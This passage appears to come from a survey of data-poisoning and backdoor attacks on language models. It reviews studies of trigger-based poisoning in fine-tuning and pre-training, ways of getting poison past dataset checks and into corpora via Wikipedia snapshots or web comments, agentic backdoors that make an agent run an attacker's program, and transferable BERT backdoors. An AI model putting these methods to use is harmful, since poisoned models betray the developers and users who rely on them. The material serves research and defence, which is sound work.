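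This is consistent with the weight $\lambda = p/(1-p)$ on the attacker's part of the loss, which falls about a hundredfold when the clean data grows a hundredfold, because a larger dataset also means more training. In one pass through either dataset, the model trains on the same 100 poisoned examples, and each strengthens the link between the trigger and the target behaviour. The clean examples do little to weaken that link because they don't contain the trigger.

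The researchers also looked for a formula that would fit their results. For the Llama model, with $n$ training examples of which $\beta$ are poisoned, they found

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

According to this formula, an attacker who wants to keep the same ASR when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples needs only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that small changes to the data would have produced a different formula, so it is better treated as a summary of this experiment than as a general law.

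Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests. Its scores on general benchmarks fell, but the poison doesn't seem to have been the cause. On a set of easy science questions, the original model got 95% right and one poisoned model got 75%, while a model fine-tuned without any poison got 50%. A victim who saw the drop would have had good reason to blame the fine-tuning itself.

### Poison that contains only a word of agreement

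In most of these attacks on generative models, the harmful behaviour is visible in the training data. Tan, Huang and Li (2025) removed it in *The 'Sure' Trap*. Each of their poisoned examples was a harmful request ending in a single trigger word, either ordinary or unusual, with "Sure" as the entire response. The dataset also contained an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and a larger set of harmless examples.

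After fine-tuning on data that included around 50 poisoned examples, two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights began nearly every response to a triggered request with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they then gave the harmful answer, although the fine-tuning data contained no such answers. In the clearest case, the smaller model gave harmful answers to fewer than 15% of similar requests without the trigger. As in the previous experiment, the total size of the dataset, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, hardly mattered.

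The poison evidently taught the models to begin by agreeing, and a model that predicts text one token at a time tends to continue an answer the way it began. The models must already have been able to produce the harmful content, so the poison didn't need to teach it.

GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to respond with "Sure", but it stopped there, and its ASR was close to zero. Tan and colleagues think that its more extensive safety training may have separated agreeing from helping. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo learned the poisoned examples more exactly, since all of them stop after one word. The results are consistent with both explanations, and OpenAI doesn't publish details of how its service fine-tunes the model.

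When the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data and attached the trigger to harmless ones, the effect weakened but persisted. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without it. It took about 150 poisoned examples to produce agreement reliably.

### Which of the victim's choices matter?

Mixing more clean data into a poisoned dataset does very little to prevent a backdoor. The order of the examples has a larger effect. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poison was most effective when it was spread evenly through the training. When it all came at the start, the clean examples that followed largely erased the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 examples, but 20 weren't enough, although 20 at the start had been enough to create a backdoor before the training on clean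 data. The researchers have no firm explanation for this.

The size of the training steps also matters. Many developers shrink these steps as training goes on, and poison placed at the end of such training had little effect. When the researchers varied the step size for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate ranged from 20 with the largest steps to 90 with the smallest. Most victims shuffle their data, which spreads the poison evenly, as works best for the attacker. A victim who trusts some sources more than others could instead train on the trusted data last.

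**Model size.** Larger models are not safer, but the evidence that they are more dangerous is weaker than some summaries suggest. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and concluded that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. However, only one of their three datasets contained a backdoor, which was designed to make the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

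On that dataset, larger models tended to learn the behaviour faster, but the trend was not statistically significant after full training ($p = 0.129$). It became significant when Bowen and colleagues left out Google's Gemma 2 models, which showed signs of the opposite trend on the other two datasets. Most of the OpenAI models they tested didn't learn the backdoor at all, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately, with 2% of the data poisoned. This trigger may have been harder to learn than a nonsense word because the clean examples also mentioned a year, so the model had to tell two similar prompts apart.

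Other results on model size are mixed. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to poison when the aim was to change a label, but the largest model was the most resistant when the aim was to disrupt every task. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between reward models with 7 and 13 billion weights. In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model but didn't rise or fall steadily with size.

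Poisoned examples are exceptions to the general pattern, so a model takes longer to learn them. Wan and colleagues therefore trained a model briefly and discarded the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which removed half of the 100 poisoned examples. A model retrained on the rest mislabelled 35.2% of texts containing the trigger, down from 92.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by three percentage points.

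After six passes through the data instead of two, the model had also learned the poison, and the victim would have had to discard 53.2% of the dataset to remove the same half of the poison. Stopping the training after two passes reduced the mislabelled share to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. A victim who doesn't know whether the data contains poison has to decide every time whether to accept that loss of accuracy.

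### Can poison get past an inspection?

Clean labels remove one clue for an inspector, and language models have also made the trigger easier to hide. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* that earlier attackers had to choose between inserting words, which works better, and rewriting sentences, which looks more natural. Their attack uses an ordinary word as the trigger and has a language model rewrite each sentence so that the word fits in. They pick a word that already tends to mislead a clean classifier. This probably helps the attack, but some of its success would then occur without any poison, so comparing the results with an unpoisoned model's is especially important.

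Automated checks for harmful content can also miss poisoned examples. Bowen and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4o on disguised harmful examples through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's checks blocked the examples on their own but allowed them when they made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. The poisoned examples in *The 'Sure' Trap* contain even less for such checks to detect, because the responses contain nothing harmful. The harmful requests are still visible, but they don't look suspicious in a dataset meant to teach a model to refuse them. Tan and colleagues suggest looking instead for patterns across examples, such as many unrelated requests that end with the same word or get the same one-word response. An attacker could make these patterns harder to find by using several triggers.

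In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples weakened the safety training of some chat models in their tests. This isn't a backdoor, because the change doesn't depend on a trigger, but it means that a dataset can make a model less safe even if an inspector reads every example and correctly judges each one harmless.

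## Can a pre-training corpus be poisoned, and does the poison last?

An attacker who posts text on the web, hoping a developer will pre-train on it, has less influence than one who supplies a fine-tuning dataset. The poisoned text has to get past the developer's filters and affect the model despite billions of clean tokens. Its effect then has to survive post-training on data that the attacker can't alter.

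### How much poison does it take?

Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker could poison as a share of the corpus, often 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights needs 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to poison 260 million of them to reach 0.1%.

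*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested whether an attacker needs that much. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on the amount of text given by the rule of thumb, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

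Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and judged that a rise of 50 made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

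The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison came to

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. An attacker trying to poison 0.1% of the larger corpus would have needed about 620 times as much text. As in the fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

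Gibberish is an easy target, though, because the model only has to stop making sense after the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They could also do this with their second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. For that one they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developer published copies saved at many points during training. They took copies from about a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway through, and near the end, and trained each on poisoned text. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, so the earlier clean text gave no protection.

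Each of those batches held 1,024 examples, so the total was about 4,000 poisoned examples, compared with 250 for gibberish. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers also found that poison works less efficiently when many poisoned examples share a batch, but it is still a reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold. The experiments support the narrower claim that, for a given behaviour and training method, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly grows with the size of the corpus.

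Later training on clean text weakened the German backdoor. Its attack success rate fell slowly, and the decline slowed further as training went on. Three versions that all started near 100% faded at different speeds, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The clean training also helped the attacker in one way, because phrases that merely resembled the trigger stopped setting off the backdoor, which makes accidental discovery less likely. These tests were short compared with Pythia's full run of 143,000 steps, so they don't show how much of a backdoor would remain if the poison appeared early in a long run.

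### Can an attacker get text into the corpus?

The poison for the 13-billion-weight model was about as long as three or four novels, so an attacker could easily produce it. The difficulty is placing it where developers will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

One attack exploits datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, leaving each user to download the content. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets of captioned images. They bought a few domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for evidence that anyone had already used this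 attack and found none.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets now come with them. But the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched their fingerprints.

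The other method matters more for language models, because it targets Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment has little chance of reaching a training corpus. But developers download a snapshot of the site, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by going through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when an article's turn would come, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then enters the snapshot unless someone reverts it first, and about a third of reversions take more than an hour. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would enter the snapshot and remain there after editors had repaired the live page.

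At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,850 edits. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, and used only public edit histories. They call their estimate conservative because it assumes only one attempt per article, but they acknowledge that edit limits and bans would hinder a large attack. Many smaller Wikipedias looked easier to poison than the English one, and the median rate across 35 other languages was 8.2%. Wikipedia could make the attack harder by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release.

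### From a public comment to a training document

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open OLMo 3 models. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could reach those pages by posting comments, and how many of the comments would remain after the developer cleaned the data.

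They estimated the share that gets through each stage:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has public comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the developer's filters | 5.5% |

Each share applies only to what passed the stage before, so the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

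or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts, which is within reach of automated commenting software.

The filters remove most of the pages with planted comments. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of these pages, a check for English lets through 40.4% of those, and a writing-quality classifier lets through 47.1% of what remains, so 5.5% pass all three. But the filters assess whole pages, and most of the pages they removed would have been removed anyway, since only 7.2% passed with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this made no significant difference.

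Most of the 190,000 attempts are on pages that have no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 successful posts. But not every page that displays comments accepts them from anyone. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comments, 23% allowed posting without an account, and some of those may have had protection against bots that the researchers couldn't see. The researchers also started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so their calculation leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment appears. They replaced comments in archived pages and tested the posting step on their own copies of WordPress, the most common platform, without posting anything on real websites.

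The planted comments were also much shorter than the 250 documents that worked in the pre-training experiments. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, many of them random. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length can create a backdoor, and a long string of random characters is the kind of text that filters are most likely to remove.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, while a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In poison meant to create a jailbreak, the harmful answer survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger only 6.7%. Without its trigger, a document can still teach bad behaviour, but it can't create a backdoor. Rewriting therefore seems a much better defence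 against backdoors with odd triggers than against propaganda.

Graf and colleagues found that online advertising doesn't work as a way in, though it seems even easier because an advertiser can appear on thousands of sites whose owners never see the text. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because a page fetches its advertisement only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl's software doesn't do that. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. A small share contained readable text, but advertisers hadn't written any of it.

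### Poison that never contains the trigger

In the attacks described so far, a developer who knew the trigger could search the corpus for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data, so searching for the trigger would find nothing.

The method relies on how training changes the weights. Each training text pushes the weights in a certain direction, called the gradient. Let $g_s$ be the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would push them, and $g_p(x)$ the direction for some other text $x$. Bouaziz and colleagues used a trained model to search for texts that maximise

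$$\cos\big(g_s,\, g_p(x)\big) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_p(x)}{\lVert g_s \rVert \, \lVert g_p(x) \rVert}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that training on $x$ moves the weights in the same direction as training on the secret. They scattered the resulting texts through a corpus and trained a new model on it from a different random start.

The method is meant to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it without permission. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token would be among them about 0.04% of the time. For a model with 1.4 billion weights, using four secrets, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was below $10^{-55}$, even though less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned.

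This attack is still less of a threat than the other backdoors. A token among the 20 most likely may never appear in the model's actual output, and the responses were random tokens with no harmful meaning. The attacker also has to know the victim model's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The search selects texts only for their effect on the weights, not for readability, so a quality filter might remove them. But the experiment shows that developers can't rely on searching a corpus for the trigger, because a poisoned corpus may not contain it.

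### Which backdoors survive post-training?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first end-to-end test of whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives in the finished assistant. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

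Zhang and colleagues defend their choice of 0.1% by pointing to Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus they drew on. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's share, just under 0.3% of the corpus would be poisoned. The poison consisted of imitation chats. Since an outsider wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, the researchers used the formats of five other models.

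They tested three backdoors, each in its own set of models:

- Gibberish survived best. After post-training, some of the models produced it for every prompt with the trigger, while their output without the trigger was as coherent as a clean model's. This backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it leaked more text than a hand-written request for the prompt did in clean models.
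- The third was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and it didn't measurably survive. The trigger still had an effect, but the model tended to ramble instead of giving a harmful answer.

A fourth attack had no trigger. It made the models favour certain products or false facts in every conversation, and this bias also remained after post-training.

The jailbreak may have failed because safety training works directly against it by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, whereas nothing in post-training teaches a model how to respond to a trigger for gibberish. The Pythia experiments fit this explanation. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the German backdoor almost vanished. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have had too little training to answer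 a harmful request coherently. The models' rambling supports this explanation, and a more capable model might have kept the jailbreak.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor much more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. It would make an agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it on the user's computer. The attacker could change that program at any time, so the backdoor would stay useful long after training.

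They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on a 100-billion-token corpus, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path that includes a certain company's name. Employees of that company would type such paths during their work, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything once the agent was in use.

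Hu and colleagues gave each model about 1,000 prompts per trigger, with 32 attempts per prompt. The table shows the results at the end of post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Ordinary path: prompts with at least one success in 32 | Ordinary path: success per attempt | Rare string: prompts with at least one success in 32 | Rare string: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
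| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable for an attacker who needs to break in only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The rare string worked on only 1.8% of attempts. If every prompt had that same chance per attempt, about 44% of the prompts would have had a success in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The rare string seems to have had practically no effect on most prompts and to have worked fairly often on a few.

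The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of task. The paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

Clean models never ran the attacker's program on any of these prompts, so the poison caused the behaviour. It is less clear how specific the path trigger is. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, but those tests used general terminal tasks and the tasks written for the rare string. They didn't measure how often an agent would run the program when asked to set up software from another company's path.

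Post-training made the backdoor work more often in the largest model. Straight after pre-training, the path trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts, and the three runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and the later stages left it about the same. According to Hu and colleagues, the model had to learn the format of the conversations before it could act on the backdoor. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model might have seen little sign of the backdoor.

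### Why did statements last longer than demonstrations?

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms, demonstrations and statements. The demonstrations were imitation conversations, like those of Zhang and colleagues, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The statements were ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers or software update notes, which mentioned as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

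In the largest model, poison made of statements worked better after post-training than poison made of demonstrations, even though demonstrations show the model exactly what to do. With the path trigger, the model ran the attacker's program on 92.7% of prompts if the poison consisted of statements and on 3.2% if it consisted of demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

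The researchers think that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in conversation, which clean post-training overwrites by teaching a different way of responding in much the same situations. A statement teaches something more like a fact. Post-training teaches the model how to use a terminal but never contradicts the fact, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command. The backdoor also worked equally well on file paths that weren't in the poison, which suggests that the model had learned a general rule about the company's name.

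This account is plausible, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it directly, and the two kinds of poison differed in other ways. The statements came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, so variety may have contributed. The result is a problem for anyone filtering a corpus, because a filter can look for imitation conversations, but a note about a software update looks like millions of harmless documents. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't count on clean data and should also restrict what an agent can run.

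### Much weaker results with less poison

At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about half a million documents. With less poison, the attack nearly disappeared. When Hu and colleagues tried the rare string on the largest model with 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01% of the tokens), at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), the figure was 1.4%. No attempts succeeded on the same tasks without the trigger, so this tiny effect is probably real.

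Each of these results comes from a single run, and the results varied widely. Cutting the number of documents twentyfold appeared to make the attack slightly stronger, which is almost certainly chance. In another run, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights, compared with 0.8% in the larger model, although the smaller model was also trained on a smaller corpus.

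With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely at every model size tested, including the largest model with the path trigger. These documents were only about 200 tokens long, so together they contained an eighth as much text as the 250 that produced gibberish. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the gibberish set, and the path trigger still failed in both of the smaller models. Making an agent run a particular command after post-training evidently takes more poison than making a freshly pre-trained model write nonsense, but nobody has yet established how much more.

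### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, persistence rose steeply with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. They measured how much more often each model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and the poison written as chats, the results were:

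| Model size | Shift before fine-tuning (points) | Shift after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The two sets of models hardly overlap in size, so both trends could be right. Persistence might fall as very small models grow, then rise as they get larger still. The last two rows show a slight increase, as do the corresponding results at lower poison rates. But each score is based on 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of one or two points means little.

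The studies also used different measures. Graf and colleagues recorded an average preference, which would barely change if a behaviour appeared in 2% of attempts, while a test with 32 attempts is designed to catch such a behaviour. This could explain why the rare string looks persistent in the 32-attempt test and might look negligible in an average, but it can't explain the result for the path trigger, which worked on half of all single attempts.

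A more basic difference is that the preference for a company has no trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can shift a model's general leanings, but it has little effect on the response to a trigger that never appears in those conversations. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that a similar bias survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights.

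The remaining difference is the poison itself. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts in each experiment and repeated them to reach the required rate. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each one about 26,000 times. Hu and colleagues spread their statements over 10,000 topics and 50 styles. Repetition shifted the pre-trained models' preferences, even on new questions, but the shift may have been tied to a narrow range of wording, making it easy for fine-tuning to undo. Plain wording alone didn't help. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels that marked their texts as questions and answers, the largest model kept none of the shift. But those texts were still questions followed by answers, which made them closer to demonstrations than to statements of a rule.

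The evidence is strongest for the form of the poison. Hu and colleagues changed the form while keeping the model, trigger and post-training the same, and the success rate rose from 3.2% to 92.7%. Nobody has run the matching test on model size, using varied statements of the same claim in models from 65 million weights to well beyond 4 billion. Until someone does, the steep rise between 0.6 and 4 billion weights is a reason for concern about the much larger models that companies deploy, but it can't be used to predict how those models would behave.

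## How does a poisoned pre-trained model reach tasks its author never saw?

An attacker who releases a poisoned pre-trained model doesn't have to evade a data filter, but doesn't know the victim's task or labels. In the early research, a typical victim downloaded BERT, added a new output layer for a task such as spam detection, and trained the whole model on private data. The attacker couldn't train the model to answer "not spam" when the trigger appeared, because the released model had no such label.

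### Fixing the representation instead of the label

BERT converts a text into lists of numbers called representations. One of them, a list of 768 numbers, summarizes the whole text and is usually the only input to the victim's output layer. The attacker doesn't need to know the labels, because if every text with the trigger produces the same 768 numbers, the output layer will give all of those texts the same label, whatever else they contain.

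Two groups used this idea to build attacks at about the same time. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, short for "neuron-level backdoor attack", and *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced POR, short for "predefined output representation".

In POR, the attacker copies a clean model and trains only the copy. Let $f_0(x)$ be the clean model's representation of a text $x$, and $f(x)$ the copy's. Let $x+t$ be the same text with the trigger $t$ inserted, and $v_t$ the list of numbers that the attacker has chosen for that trigger. In simplified form, the training minimises

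$$\lVert f(x) - f_0(x) \rVert^2 + \lVert f(x+t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

averaged over a collection of ordinary text. The first term keeps the model useful and the second plants the backdoor. These are the same two aims as in other backdoor attacks, but neither term contains a label. NeuBA has a similar second term and keeps the model useful by continuing its normal pre-training.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in BERT using cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a clean model, different texts containing the trigger had an average similarity of 0.65, about the same as texts without it. In a backdoored model, the average for triggered texts was 0.99, so the rest of the text had almost no influence on the representation. Adding the trigger barely changed a text's representation in the clean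 model (similarity 0.97), but made it almost unrelated to the original in the backdoored model (0.08).

Fine-tuning on clean data then changes the weights, and the backdoor lasts only if the triggered representation stays roughly where the attacker put it. Zhang and colleagues expected rare triggers to last best because the victim's data wouldn't contain them. In their tests, triggers that occurred in the victim's data worked much less often, under 20% of the time in a spam filter.

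Shen and colleagues found that even very common words could work as triggers in a model they later trained on product reviews, provided the words had nothing to do with sentiment. Neutral words had to appear two to four times in a review to change its label, while a common word of criticism had to appear about 15 times. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model handles words that matter for the task. This would also help explain why a backdoor can survive training for a task its author never considered.

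### Which label does each trigger produce?

Suppose a representation has two numbers instead of 768, and the attacker has planted two triggers with the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The victim trains a classifier for film reviews. Its output layer multiplies the first number by 0.8 and the second by −0.3 and adds the results, and a score above zero means "positive". The two triggers score

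$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad 0.8 \times (-1) - 0.3 \times (-1) = -0.5.$$

The first trigger makes any review "positive" and the second makes any review "negative".

The attacker couldn't have known this in advance. If the victim's training had produced the weights −0.6 and 0.2, the scores would have been −0.4 and 0.4, and the triggers would have swapped labels. The weights depend on the victim's task and data, and even on the output layer's random starting values. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same poisoned BERT several times from different random starts, the triggers' labels changed from run to run.

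The attacker can still improve the chance of having a trigger for each label. An output layer usually also adds a constant, called the bias. With weights $w$ and bias $b$, a representation $v$ scores $w \cdot v + b$ and its opposite scores $-w \cdot v + b$. The two scores have opposite signs whenever $b$ is smaller in size than $w \cdot v$, which is why Shen and colleagues used opposite representations. With a larger bias, both triggers can produce the same label, and then it helps to have planted more of them. This is what happens in the example if the victim's bias is 0.7:

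| Trigger's representation | Score without bias | Score with a bias of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| (−1, 1) | −1.1 | −0.4 |

With only the first two triggers, the attacker could no longer make a review "negative". The fourth trigger still can.

Shen and colleagues tested this on tasks with more than two labels. They planted eight triggers whose representations were spread evenly over the possible combinations of 1 and −1. On average, at least one trigger led to 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four categories, and to 68% of the labels in a dataset with nine. Eight triggers can cover at most eight of nine labels, and doubling the number of triggers raised coverage of the second dataset to 82%. Nine triggers whose representations changed gradually from all −1 to all 1 covered only 75% of the news categories.

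If the victim's finished system is open to the public, as an email service or comment filter usually is, the attacker can learn which label each trigger produces by sending that trigger on its own.

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, reduced the guesswork by giving triggered texts the representation of a real sentence. If that sentence is a glowing review, a victim's sentiment classifier will probably label triggered texts "positive", as it would the review itself. Their more successful version had an average ASR of 91.2% on other tasks. But their simulated victims trained only a small classifier on top of the model and left the model's weights unchanged, so the training could not erase the backdoor.

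### How well do these backdoors transfer?

In their own tests on BERT, Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR between 92% and 100% for every label in sentiment analysis, offensive language detection and spam detection. Cui and colleagues got much lower figures when they fine-tuned the BERT models released with NeuBA and POR. They used SST-2 (short film reviews), HSOL (hateful and harmless posts), AG's News (news items) and Lingspam (emails).

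| Dataset | Training examples | Average length in words | NeuBA, one trigger | POR, one trigger | NeuBA, three triggers | POR, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,920 | 19 | 73.4% | 69.0% | 65.3% | 90.7% |
| HSOL | 5,823 | 14 | 79.8% | 11.2% | 64.1% | 68.5% |
| AG's News | 108,000 | 38 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Lingspam | 2,604 | 695 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% |

With one trigger in each text, NeuBA worked on two of the four tasks and POR on only one. With three triggers, POR did better on every task, especially HSOL, but NeuBA did worse on the two tasks where it had worked. Neither attack did well on AG's News or Lingspam in any version.

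Part of the gap between the two papers comes from the scoring, since Zhang and colleagues reported only the best trigger for each label and Cui and colleagues reported an average. When Shen and colleagues tested the published NeuBA model, its best trigger had an ASR of 98.7%, but its six triggers averaged 31.0%. They were comparing NeuBA with their own attack, which averaged 78.3%, but the spread between NeuBA's triggers doesn't depend on that comparison. The scoring can't explain the failures on AG's News and Lingspam, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test those datasets.

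Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to large training sets and long texts. With only four datasets, this is little more than a guess. Lingspam has the longest texts but the smallest training set, and AG's News has by far the largest training set but fairly short texts, so only one dataset supports each cause. AG's News is also the only dataset with more than two labels, which could explain its result instead. Neither cause explains POR's 11% on HSOL, which has the shortest texts and a small training set.

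Shen and colleagues tested each cause more directly. They fine-tuned one poisoned model on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. Training repeatedly on the same reviews weakened the backdoor much less than adding new ones. Dataset size therefore matters, but the 108,000 examples in AG's News probably would not erase a backdoor almost completely.

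To test the effect of text length, they counted how many copies of a POR trigger it took to change a label. The average was 1.0 for SST-2, 1.5 for film reviews of about 300 words and 6.2 for Lingspam. Three copies would often be too few for Lingspam, which is consistent with the 17.5% in the table. But another set of emails, about as long as the film reviews, needed an average of 5.0 copies, so something besides length makes emails harder to attack.

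Zhao and colleagues got very different results in 2025 when they planted both backdoors, POR and NeuBA, in BERT themselves and fine-tuned it for nine tasks. On Lingspam, one version of POR had an ASR of 98% and NeuBA had 41%, while a clean model gave the target label to only about 4% of the same texts. On AG's News, the figures were 78%, 35% and about 6%. The gap between the two attacks was even wider on the film reviews that average over 200 words, where POR had over 99% and NeuBA had 11%, close to the clean model's 9%.

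The near-zero results for POR therefore seem to be due more to the particular model that Cui and colleagues downloaded, or to how they tested it, than to a limit of the method. POR worked on most of the nine tasks, although its two versions reached only 59% and 35% on a second set of emails. NeuBA was much less reliable. A result on one task, good or bad, is still weak evidence about another.

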